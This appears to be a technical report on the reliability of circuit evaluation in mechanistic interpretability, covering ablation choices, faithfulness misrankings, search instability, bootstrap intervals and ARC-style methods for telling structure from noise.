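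The choice of replacement doesn't always change the conclusion. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* studies a model that learns from examples to give sums that are one too high. The researchers ablated the heads responsible for the extra one, separately using zeros, averages and values specific to each prompt. In all three cases, accuracy on the altered sums fell to 0% and accuracy on ordinary sums rose to 100%. With an effect this large, the choice of replacement could make little difference.

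A better experimental design can also make results depend less on the replacement method. Gong and colleagues repeated their search for backup heads with zeros, averages, resampled activations and random values of similar size. With each replacement, their method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% to 97% of the time, compared with 60% to 75% when heads were ranked by single ablations.

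### When the score favours the worse circuit

If changing the replacement only raised or lowered all the scores together, researchers could still use them to choose between circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they can, using fourteen tasks. Four of the tasks had published circuits in pretrained language models, and the other ten came from InterpBench, a benchmark of small models with known mechanisms.

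For each pair of circuits of the same size, the researchers compared two measures:

- **Faithfulness**, calculated from the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's on 100 prompts, with resampled, average or zero replacements.
- **Behaviour**, usually the share of answers on 100 other prompts that matched the full model's, always with resampled replacements.

A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the better faithfulness score behaves worse. Geng and colleagues attribute such cases partly to context distortion, in which the circuit's components receive altered inputs from the rest of the network and therefore compute something different.

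They first made controlled pairs by replacing some of the edges or heads in known circuits with others. On Greater-Than, where the model has to complete a year so that it is later than one already given, resampling misranked 4.4% of these pairs and zero ablation misranked 53.4%, which is no better than chance. But in comparisons between the published indirect object circuit and edited versions of it, zero ablation misranked 3.9% of pairs, while mean ablation misranked 33.9%.

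They then compared circuits that four automated search methods had found for the language-model tasks. The table gives the share of pairs misranked.

| Search method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP (edge attribution patching) | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG (with integrated gradients) | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP (learned on-off switches) | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

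Many of the pairs misranked under resampling differed little in behaviour. The average gap was between 0.9 and 2.0 percentage points, and on most of these tasks one point is three answers out of 300. The two measures also used different prompts, so ordinary sampling variation could have reversed some pairs. The misrankings under zero ablation are harder to explain this way, because 65% of the misranked controlled pairs for the language-model tasks had a gap of at least five points, compared with 12% under resampling.

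To test whether context distortion caused the misrankings, Geng and colleagues selected 100 that persisted on both sets of prompts. They restored the intact model's signals on some connections outside both circuits, then checked whether the better circuit now ranked higher on faithfulness. For each misranking, they tried up to 50 random selections of connections and counted a success only if the same selection also worked on the second set of prompts. Restoring the signals reversed 96 of the 100 misrankings. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

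The result is good evidence that the altered inputs contributed to those misrankings. It is weaker evidence about how much they contribute to misranking in general, because the researchers chose the cases and needed only one success in up to 50 attempts. It would help to know how often the same search reverses rankings that were already correct. The restored signals may also supply information that neither circuit could compute on its own, which is why Geng and colleagues present the procedure as a diagnosis, not a new score.

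The measure of behaviour is also limited because it runs each circuit with resampled activations. When zero ablation and resampling rank two circuits differently, the study always counts zero ablation as wrong. The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% on Greater-Than therefore measures disagreement with resampling, and a study that used zero ablation to measure behaviour might find more errors under resampling. By the current measure, the published Docstring circuit matched the model on only 34% of held-out answers, so circuits that researchers accept on other grounds can also score poorly.

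### Different questions can have different answers

Miller and colleagues argue that methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because the ablation helps define the task. Their clearest example is a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program. At each position in a string, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries information about token positions, which is the same for every input. A circuit can omit this edge under resampling, which leaves the information intact, but needs it under zero ablation, which destroys the information.

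Earlier work had defined the correct circuit by zero ablation but searched for it by resampling, and three search methods seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues also defined the correct circuit by resampling and had all three methods score edges, the methods recovered it perfectly. The choice of ablation also affects what counts as the circuit in the indirect object task. Under zero ablation, the circuit must include everything needed to produce the right name, including whatever leads the model to predict a name at all. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves that context, so the circuit only has to explain how the model picks between the names.

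*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a similar point about the difference between removing a component's contribution and replacing it with one from another input. Suppose a network answers "yes" when its total evidence is positive, and two components each contribute 0.5. Removing either leaves 0.5, so neither is necessary for the "yes". On another input, each contributes −0.75 and the answer is "no". Replacing just one of the original contributions with its value from that input gives 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, which changes the answer to "no".

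Recent work increasingly treats the replacement method as part of the claim about a circuit. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) evaluates a circuit with a stated set of replacement rules. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures how results for the same heads change with the intervention, without assuming that one circuit is correct under every intervention.

Under this defence, loss caused by a misleading swap in causal scrubbing still counts against the claim that the activations are interchangeable. But the size of that loss doesn't measure the value of the information the hypothesis left out. In the first toy network, that information is worth 1, but resampling gives a loss of 2 and zero ablation gives a loss of 101. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) approaches this problem by examining how much of an ablation's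 effect any disturbance of the same size at the same place would have caused.

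## Variation across prompts, seeds and dataset versions

Even with the replacement method fixed, a reported remainder is an estimate from a limited sample. Different test prompts or different donors (the inputs that supply the replacement activations) would have given a different number. If a search algorithm found the circuit, it might have found a different circuit on other data.

| What varies | What it affects | How to measure the effect |
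|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | The score of a given circuit | Resample the test prompts |
| Donor inputs | The score of a given circuit | Repeat the swaps with other donors |
| Discovery data | Which circuit the search finds | Repeat the search on new prompts |
| Random seeds | The search, or the trained network itself | Repeat the search, or train more copies |
| Wording of the task | The score, the circuit found, or both | Test each circuit on other wordings |

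Testing a circuit on more prompts makes its score more precise, but it doesn't make the search more stable. A circuit could score 90%, give or take one point, and a second search could still find a circuit with the same score that has only half of the first one's edges.

### How small errors become percentage points

Loss recovered is a ratio, so its precision depends on the gap between the baseline and original losses. If that gap is D and the hypothesis recovers a share R, a small error e in one of the losses shifts the result by about

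- −e/D if the error is in the scrubbed loss;
- (1 − R)·e/D if it is in the baseline loss;
- R·e/D if it is in the original loss.

In Redwood's induction-head experiments, D was only 0.053 nats. The table assumes, for illustration, that one of the losses is 0.002 nats too high.

| Loss with the error | Shift at 35% recovered | Shift at 90% recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Scrubbed | −3.8 points | −3.8 points |
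| Baseline | +2.4 points | +0.4 points |
| Original | +1.4 points | +3.5 points |

The same error in the scrubbed loss would shift the result by only 0.03 points for a hypothesis about a whole language model, where the gap is 7.8 nats.

Faithfulness scores are unstable when ablating every edge barely changes the model's score, because that change is the denominator. Rai and colleagues had to exclude one version of their box task, in which colours label the boxes, because this happened in Qwen2.5-7B. Resampling the test prompts could shift the circuit's faithfulness on that version by about 122 percentage points, and a circuit found on another version scored 249% on it.

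Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found the same problem on individual prompts. They measured how far the model's preference for the right answer moved between a corrupted prompt and the original, then compared the circuit with the full model:

unfaithfulness = |1 − (circuit's change / full model's change)|

If the full model's preference changes by 0.5 and the circuit's by 0.45, unfaithfulness is 0.1. If the changes are 0.002 and 0.042, unfaithfulness is 20, although the absolute difference is 0.04 rather than 0.05.

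On one subject-verb agreement prompt, a circuit in GPT-2 small had an unfaithfulness of about 20, while most circuits for similar prompts scored well. On the same prompt, a circuit with 31 edges scored 0.27 and a larger one about 80. The worst scores generally came from prompts on which the full model's preference hardly changed. The absolute difference between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts, so the extreme scores did not indicate that the circuits had failed to an extreme degree.

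The denominator is only part of the explanation. Wu and colleagues also found that when the model's response is stronger, the most important edges contribute much more, while the many minor edges contribute only slightly more. A circuit that omits the minor edges therefore misses a larger share of a weak response.

### A paired bootstrap interval

Comparing two hypotheses on the same texts with the same donors removes much of the noise. An unusually hard text or an especially misleading donor raises both scrubbed losses, so it has little effect on the difference between them.

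Suppose each scrubbed loss has a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 0.002 nats. If the two losses are measured with separate texts and donors, their difference has a standard error of about 0.0028 nats, or 5.3 percentage points of recovery when the denominator is 0.053 nats. If pairing gives the two errors a correlation of 0.9, the standard error falls to 0.0009 nats, or 1.7 points. Redwood's rules for typical and atypical attention raised recovery by only three points. Under these assumptions, that gain would be indistinguishable from noise in an unpaired comparison and less than two standard errors in a paired one.

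A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. For two hypotheses, A and B, researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Treat each text as one unit, because predictions within a text are related. Choose several sets of donors for each text in advance.
2. For each text and donor set, record the original loss, the baseline loss and the scrubbed losses under A and B, along with the number of predictions.
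3. Draw the original number of texts at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Keep all the losses from a text together. Resample each drawn text's donor sets in the same way.
4. Average each loss over the predictions in the resample. Calculate loss recovered for A, for B, and the difference between them.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results gives an interval for each of the three quantities.

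Averaging the numerator and denominator across texts before dividing stops a few texts with tiny denominators from dominating the result. If the average denominator is still close to zero in some resamples, an interval in nats is more informative than one in percentage points. Two causal scrubbing hypotheses may require donors with different features. Researchers can then test both hypotheses on the same texts and use the same donors where both allow them.

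The interval applies to a fixed hypothesis on texts similar to the ones tested. It will be too favourable if researchers refined the hypothesis on those texts, so they need to keep some texts out of the refinement. To include variation from an automated search, they would have to resample the discovery data, repeat the search, and score each new circuit on held-out prompts.

### Formal tests of a given circuit

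Shi and colleagues use hypothesis tests of equivalence, independence and minimality to check whether a circuit has the properties it should have.

Of the six published circuits tested, those that researchers had built into a network by hand met the criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. The induction circuit, for example, failed only the equivalence test. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite this work as evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity.

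A circuit can pass the equivalence test, which compares how often the circuit and the full model outperform each other, simply because too few prompts were used. Suppose a circuit outperforms the model on 45% of prompts. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 5 points, so the result is compatible with an even split. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error falls to 1.6 points, and 45% is clearly different from an even split. The verdict is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of prompts and the largest acceptable difference.

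These tests also say nothing about whether another search would have found the same circuit.

### Why repeated searches find different circuits

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit search as a two-stage estimate. The search first averages each edge's effect over a sample of prompts, then keeps the edges whose averages are high enough. Small errors in the averages can change which edges the search keeps.

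If an edge's effect has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, its average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 0.03. An edge whose true average is 0.1 above the cutoff will be in almost every circuit, but one only 0.01 above it will be in about 62%. A network with a long tail of small contributions may have many edges near the cutoff, so repeated searches will return different ones.

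Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual indirect object prompts, to separate variation in the network itself from errors in fast search methods. Even the exact effects varied widely between prompts. Fast gradient-based methods added error, and selecting edges for a circuit turned this combined variation into larger differences between circuits.

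Their main experiments covered indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They made 100 bootstrap copies of each dataset and repeated the whole search on every copy. They also tried new datasets, paraphrased prompts, different corrupted inputs, and medians instead of averages. The circuits were highly unstable under nearly all of these changes.

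The variation between prompts may be random fluctuation, or it may arise because the network handles some prompts differently from others. An edge with an average effect of 0.5 could have roughly that effect on every prompt, or it could have an effect of 1 on half of the prompts and none on the rest.

Some of the instability comes from the search method. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the output's sensitivity to an edge over small steps from the corrupted input to the original, then multiplies that average by the edge's total change. Wu and colleagues propose CEAP, which instead multiplies the sensitivity at each step by the edge's change in that step and adds the results.

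If an edge's value rises from 0 to 0.1 in the first step and to 1 in the second, with sensitivities of 5 and 1, EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average sensitivity, giving a score of 1 × 3 = 3. CEAP multiplies each step's change by that step's sensitivity, giving 5 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.4. CEAP's score is lower because the edge hardly changed while the output was most sensitive to it. The researchers prove that when a network's output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP's measure always ranks the branches by how much freezing each one would change the output. The measure behind EAP-IG can rank them differently.

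A comparison of CEAP and EAP-IG used four models and three tasks, with four subsets of 1,000 prompts drawn from about 10,000 per task. Circuits found by CEAP overlapped across subsets at least as much as those found by EAP-IG, with similar faithfulness. A better scoring method can therefore reduce the instability, but this comparison kept each prompt wording separate.

### Circuits found on other versions of the task

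Wu and colleagues searched for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, and the circuits fell into two groups that matched the prompts' templates. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no edges across groups. They also found that circuits varied with the template in Pythia-160M and in the other two tasks.

They argue that a search may never find a complete circuit for a task, because people can express the task in countless ways. OpenAI's weight-sparse models did not solve the problem, since they also used different circuits for different templates. Overlap between templates increased with sparsity, but on one of the coding tasks, overlap with circuits for other tasks increased by a comparable amount. The model may therefore have been reusing the same parts for more purposes instead of developing one general method.

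Low overlap doesn't establish that the model uses different methods, because equally faithful circuits can have few edges in common. Testing each circuit on the other versions of the task is more direct. Rai and colleagues did this with seven versions of indirect object identification. They changed the order of the names, used passive sentences, included a third person, inserted an extra sentence, or replaced names with labels such as "Person X" and "Person Y". The table gives faithfulness for circuits containing 5% of the edges.

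| Model | Names circuit on names | Labels circuit on names | Labels circuit on labels | Names circuit on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

In all three models, the circuit found on one dataset version scored lower on the other version than the circuit found there. A search that ablated each edge directly gave the same pattern in GPT-2. The transferred circuit scored 0.65 on names, compared with 0.94 for the circuit found on names, and 0.62 on labels, compared with 0.90 for the circuit found on labels. The transferred circuits still recovered more than half of the behaviour, so the models probably use part of the same mechanism for both versions.

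To decide whether a shortfall was larger than sampling noise, the researchers drew two bootstrap samples from the 200 test prompts for each version and compared their scores. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the 95th percentile of the differences as the version's noise floor. The floors had a median of 5.6 points and ranged from 1.3 to 21.9 in the versions they analysed. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the shortfall exceeded the larger of the two versions' floors.

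Across all tasks, 100 of the 272 transfers failed by this rule. If sampling of the test prompts were the only cause, we would expect about seven. But the noise floor leaves out variation from the search itself, which the indirect object scores for GPT-2 suggest is considerable. The circuit found on prompts that mention the giver first often did better on other versions than the circuits found on those versions:

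| Test version | Circuit found on that version | Circuit found on giver-first prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra sentence | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Passive | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Three people | 0.56 | 0.68 |

One possible explanation for these results is that the search found a better circuit on the giver-first prompts. A separate mechanism for each version would not explain them. Some transfers may also have failed because of chance variation in the search, and repeating the search several times on each version would show how many.

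Rai and colleagues also grouped prompts by their edge scores, without telling the clustering algorithm which version each prompt came from. They first looked at the seven pairs of versions in which each version's circuit failed on the other. The algorithm put all of the indirect object prompts, and 87% to 99% of the box prompts, into groups dominated by one version. For four of these pairs, circuits found on the groups clearly worked on different versions, compared with two pairs when the prompts were split at random. For the remaining pairs of versions, the groups were not consistently more distinct than random ones. The evidence for separate mechanisms is therefore strongest for a few pairs.

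### Different edges with the same copying mechanism

Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in which a model reads five words, a target word and ten distractors, then sees the first five words again and has to predict the target. They kept this rule fixed and varied how common the words were in the training data, which should not change the model's method. They searched for circuits in five Pythia models, using three fresh sets of prompts for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control condition. This gave 75 circuits.

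Circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In Pythia 1.4B, the average overlap (the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either) was 0.385 within bands and 0.366 between them. The difference was statistically reliable in every model, so a researcher who compared only edges might conclude that the models copy common and rare words differently.

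Circuits from different sets of prompts in the same band performed almost equally well on each other's test data. To compare bands, the researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions, then added the edges found in only one. In Pythia 1.4B, these extra edges raised accuracy by 76 points on their own band and by 73 points on the others. Across the five models, the average benefit to other conditions was 81% to 97% of the benefit to the original one. In the four larger models, the edges shared by at least three conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

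The researchers also swapped activations between prompts from different bands at the position where the model makes its prediction. The model then gave the other prompt's answer about as often as it did after swaps within a band. This is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than equal circuit scores, because it doesn't depend on which edges the search selected.

Some differences between bands remained. Extra edges helped their own band by 1.6 to 2.9 points more than the others, a small but statistically significant advantage. The advantage was not significant with mean ablation and almost disappeared with zero ablation, but zero ablation left the three largest models close to chance, so there was little performance left to compare. In Pythia 1.4B, circuits from rare words scored 92% on common words, while circuits from common words scored only 72% on rare ones. The researchers attribute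 this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

To check that their method could detect separate mechanisms, the researchers trained ten small transformers that differed only in their random seeds. Each model had to copy from the prompt when given one cue and answer from a memorised table when given another. Seven models learned both rules, and in six of them direct ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and table lookup relied on MLPs. In those six models, the average overlap was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

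The control shows that the method can detect a large difference between mechanisms, but not that it would detect a partial one, such as the difference between two versions of a task that share most of their heads. The control also shows why training seeds matter, since three models did not learn both rules and a fourth failed the ablation check. A circuit found in one trained network may not describe another network with the same architecture and training data.

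### Noise to average away, or several mechanisms?

If the variation is noise, researchers should combine repeated searches. In the copying experiments, keeping the edges found in most searches raised accuracy by about 5 points and hardly changed how well the circuits transferred between bands. Combining searches makes sense there because each circuit already worked on the prompts used to find the others.

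Averaging can hide variation that comes from different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues found circuits on mixtures of two tasks, and 88% to 99% of the edges in these circuits also appeared in at least one of the circuits for the separate tasks, so a single circuit combined parts of two mechanisms.

The same problem affects loss recovered. Suppose a hypothesis recovers 90% of the loss on one wording and 60% on another, with equal denominators. On an even mixture of the two, it recovers 75%, which is not its score on either wording. Using ten times as many prompts would make the interval around 75% much narrower but wouldn't fix this mismatch.

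The studies reach different conclusions partly because they changed different features of the prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only which words the model had to copy, while Rai and colleagues also changed sentence structure, the number of people or objects, and the position of the answer. The copying results therefore don't rule out separate mechanisms for different wordings. But not every change in wording requires a new circuit. Circuits transferred in both directions between all nine pairs of sequence-completion versions and three of the five pairs of addition versions, so the search for a general circuit seems less hopeless than Wu and colleagues suggest.

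## Tests that separate structure from noise in the remainder

With enough prompts and donors, researchers can measure a remainder precisely and still not know whether it contains anything they could explain, because that depends on what counts as noise.

### A definition of noise

A remainder is noise, relative to a hypothesis, if no addition to that hypothesis would predict it and still be much shorter than the network itself. When Redwood added a few rules about quotation marks and common words to its account of induction heads, recovery rose by three points, so those three points of the remainder were structure. The rest would be noise if researchers could predict it only by copying out most of the weights.

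The distinction between structure and noise comes from information theory. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A random string needs a program about as long as itself, even though "it's random" describes everything important about it. A related measure, sophistication, counts only the structured part. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains sophistication as the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the string is a typical member. The information needed to pick the string out of that set looks random.

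The definition of noise also needs a limit on computation. According to the same post, a random seed and a short program containing only the game rules and the training algorithm are enough to reproduce AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without any training data. Without a limit, "run the training again" would be a short statement that predicts everything the network does, so nothing in the network would count as noise.

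Nobody can prove in general that a remainder is noise, because failing to find a short description of it doesn't show that none exists. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer could learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. Structure in a network's weights could in principle be equally hard to find.

### Noise in the measurement and noise in the weights

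ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example that separates sampling error from unstructured computation. A circuit reads 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A simple estimate of its average output is 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Testing about 10,000 random inputs would reveal this difference. It is too large to be a coincidence across 2¹⁰⁰ unrelated inputs.

One possible explanation is that different parts of the circuit reuse the same input bits, so their values are correlated. Another is that only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. If each output were a coin toss, the number of 1s would typically differ from 512 by about 16, and here it differs by only about 10.

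In the second case, the fact that only ten bits matter is structure. The exact figure of 49% is what ARC calls "unexplainable randomness". Testing more inputs would reduce sampling error, but this figure would remain because it is a real property of the circuit. In a trained network, interference between features that share neurons may be this kind of noise.

### Treating unexplained terms as uncorrelated

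Redwood Research argues for leaving such noise out of an explanation, because a hypothesis that had to reproduce every output would have to explain the outputs of a network with random, untrained weights, which does nothing interesting. Explaining that network's average loss requires only the claim that its outputs are unrelated to the right answers.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, set out the general principle. If nothing is known about how two quantities X and Y are related, the default estimate is

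average of XY = average of X × average of Y

The main example is the number of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If x and x + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln N)². Known correlations, such as the fact that x + 2 must be odd if x is an odd prime, raise this estimate by about 30%. Assuming independence gives the same first estimate for x and x + 1, which is badly wrong because one of them is always even.

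The estimate can therefore differ from the true number by chance, and someone may later notice a correlation that changes the estimate completely. The calculated probabilities account only for chance, as does a bootstrap interval around a remainder.

Causal scrubbing presumes, throughout the network, that any correlation the hypothesis doesn't specify is irrelevant. Redwood proved that the test's inputs are as random as they can be while preserving the relationships that the hypothesis specifies. The remainder is the net effect of breaking the other correlations.

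Christiano and his co-authors want to formalise this reasoning as a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and always returns a best guess. They list six properties it should have, but they knew of no estimator with all six. One of these properties is that irrelevant arguments should not change the estimate.

They don't require every valid argument to improve the estimate, because they expect some to make it worse. This can also happen with a circuit hypothesis. In the earlier example, the hypothesis left out both a second mechanism and the suppressing components, and the remainder was zero. Adding only the suppressing components makes the hypothesis more complete but raises the remainder to 0.3 nats.

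### Estimating a network's output from its weights

ARC has turned this approach into a testable goal called the matching sampling principle. Under this principle, an algorithm given a suitable explanation of a network's structure should be able to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. The algorithm must not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. For example, suppose its default estimate is 0, and it tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 each time. It should then estimate the average as 100/2ⁿ, whereas sampling would estimate it as 1.

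If the network outputs 1 on every input, the algorithm can return that result only when the explanation includes a reason for it. A large error would therefore suggest that the explanation is missing some structure. The principle is still a conjecture, and it allows explanations that are as long as the network itself and that no person could read. Such an explanation could meet ARC's standard and still be too long to count as structure under the definition above.

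Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) reached the goal for networks with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their method follows the distribution of activations layer by layer. It tracks the means, the covariances and more complicated correlations up to a chosen order K, and drops most of the rest. They proved that, for a fixed depth and a width of n neurons, the method can reach a given accuracy about n times faster than sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and fairly small errors.

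In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling did. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* also reports that the method has a larger advantage on rare outputs. In some cases, the method estimated to within 30% probabilities that were 100 times too low for sampling to detect with similar computation.

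These results support the presumption of independence in wide random networks, because dropping the more complicated correlations reduces accuracy only slightly. The researchers conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. Each extra order would then reduce the error in the tested networks by a factor of 64, ignoring a constant that depends on K.

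Training changes this, because particular complicated correlations can become important. ARC expects its algorithm to need advice on which ones to track, but doesn't yet have a general way to produce that advice. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes experiments on estimating the probability of rare outputs in transformers with one to four layers, but these don't fully explain what training adds. ARC's working assumption is that any large departure from a sound default estimate has a structural reason. The researcher quoted earlier admits that ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of identifying such structure and using it in an estimate.

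### Compact proofs

Presuming independence gives a best guess, whereas Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) sought a guarantee in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy by attending much more to larger numbers and copying the number they attended to.

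Gross and colleagues used this account to write programs that read a network's weights and prove a minimum accuracy for the network. Where the account leaves part of the network unexplained, the program has to use the worst case for that part. The researchers compare this to an ablation that replaces the unexplained part with the most harmful values possible. They measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

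| What the proof does | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Checks only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also groups the smaller numbers together | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also avoids multiplying out the attention matrices | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first and guarantees an accuracy less than five points lower. Shorter proofs rely more on the account of the mechanism, so their guarantees weaken more where that account is only approximate. Among proofs that used the same simplified description of attention, the guarantee was generally higher for networks that fitted the description more closely.

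Much of the shortfall in a 32% guarantee comes from small errors that we can't assume will cancel in a proof, so the guarantee doesn't mean that the account has missed two-thirds of the mechanism. The attention scores depend on a product of four matrices. In one network, the researchers removed the simple structure from each matrix and examined the remainders, which looked like noise. The product of these remainders could change the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. This is small, since raising a number by one increases its attention score by about 7.

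A short proof has to put an upper limit on the error without multiplying out the matrices. If it assumes that each matrix stretches its input as much as it can and that these effects line up, the limit is about 43. Measuring each matrix's size in a way that takes less compute gives 2,732, more than six times the difference in score between 0 and 63. The best shortcut tried on this error gave 5.7.

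Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't build up across a network. If so, a compact proof falls short partly because it misses structure and partly because it doesn't assume the errors are independent. They suggest that future work could replace worst-case guarantees with heuristic ones like those ARC is developing.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which cites two later papers on compact proofs, presents the method as a way to grade any causal explanation of a network. The tightness of the guarantee measures the explanation's accuracy, and the length of the proof measures its simplicity. The original experiments don't show whether this would work on language models, because the networks had no MLPs or layer normalisation. Even in these small networks, the researchers could not significantly shorten the part of the proof about copying.

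### Adversarial validation

In an appendix, Redwood proposes another way to look for missing structure, an idea it credits largely to ARC. A critic adds detail to a hypothesis and checks whether the score changes considerably. The combined test allows a swap only if both the original hypothesis and the critic's addition allow it.

This exposes the false hypothesis about the hash-guessing game. The critic adds that the game mode matters, so inputs can be swapped only with others of the same mode, EASY or HARD. The score then falls from 2.625 points to 0.25, the model's actual score. In the example of two features on one neuron, the critic can require both halves of the interference to come from the same input, which raises the error from 2.00 back to 3.92.

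The definition of noise suggests a limit on what the critic may add to a hypothesis. An addition that forbids every swap would remove any remainder, so an addition shows that part of the remainder was structure only if it is much shorter than the network. Redwood mentions a possible limit on how much a hypothesis may reduce the randomness of the swaps, but had not worked this out.

Some false hypotheses would pass the test. *Practical Pitfalls* describes a program whose answers are always 2 too high. A critic could forbid swaps that change the last number, but the average error would still be 2.

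In the more general case, a critic may need to rewrite the network differently from the original hypothesis, for example by splitting a neuron's output into other features. Both versions give the same output as the network, but their graphs may have incompatible shapes. Redwood didn't know how to combine hypotheses in such cases, and ARC had not solved the problem either.

### What each source predicts

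Researchers can also run several simpler tests and compare the pattern of results. The predictions in the table are this report's own inferences from the evidence about each source, not published results.

| Source of the remainder | Larger circuit | Joint ablation | Different replacement | New donors and prompts | New training seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many small contributions | Shrinks gradually | Damage is roughly the sum of separate effects | Changes in size but remains | Average repeats | Similar total from different components |
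| Backup pathways | Drops when one sufficient path goes in | Damage exceeds the sum | May change sharply if some values trigger a backup | Repeats on similar prompts | Backups may recur in other heads |
| Features that share neurons | Shrinks, but unrelated features come in too | No fixed pattern | Changes, as each value disturbs different features | Varies with the donor's other features | Different features interfere |
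| Feature dictionary error | Levels off above zero without error nodes | May exceed the sum across layers | Changes in size but remains | Largest on the same prompts | Similar size with a new dictionary |
| Narrow heuristics | Drops for one group of inputs at a time | Damage falls on inputs that use those rules | Changes in size but remains | Changes with the mix of prompts | Similar rules in different neurons |
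| Wrong hypothesis | Remains if only the components' roles are wrong | No fixed pattern | Usually remains | Grows on prompts that separate the true feature from the proposed one | Repeats if the networks share a mechanism |
| Replacement method | Shrinks, as the test replaces less | Often grows | Changes greatly | Varies with donors, but the average repeats | Repeats |
| Sampling variation | No consistent change | No consistent change | No consistent change | Averages out | No consistent change |

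No single test can identify a source of the remainder. For example, enlarging the circuit shrinks the remainder whether it comes from small contributions or from harmful replacement values, so researchers would also have to change the replacement method to distinguish the two causes. Several sources may also be present at once and produce a mixed pattern.

Gross and colleagues found the same mechanism in all 151 networks, which is good evidence of structure. But when a model is retrained several times, a detail that appears in only one of the resulting networks isn't necessarily noise. Two networks trained on modular addition could use different frequencies, and a short list of each network's frequencies would still help predict its outputs.

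### Splitting the variance between prompts and donors

The test with new donors can give more than a yes or no answer. Researchers can measure how much of the variation in the remainder belongs to the prompts and how much depends on the donors:

remainder = overall average + prompt effect + donor-dependent part

The prompt effect is the same whichever donors the test uses. With made-up numbers, the calculation goes as follows.

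1. Take 400 prompts and draw ten sets of donors independently for each one.
2. For every prompt and donor set, subtract the original loss from the scrubbed loss. Suppose the average difference is 0.40 nats.
3. Calculate the variance of the ten results for each prompt, then average these variances over all prompts. Suppose the answer is 0.90, which estimates the donor-dependent variance.
4. Average the ten results for each prompt and calculate the variance of the 400 averages. Suppose it is 0.25. This includes the variance of the prompt effects and a tenth of the donor-dependent variance, because each average covers ten donor sets.
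5. Subtract that tenth:

repeatable variance = 0.25 − 0.90/10 = 0.16

repeatable share = 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.90) = 15%

With only one donor set per prompt, 85% of the variation in the results would come from the donors. But the repeatable differences are still large, with a standard deviation of 0.4 nats, the same as the average remainder.

As a check, researchers can average each prompt's results over the first five donor sets, do the same for the other five, and correlate the two lists of averages. With these variances, the correlation should be about 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.90/5), or 0.47.

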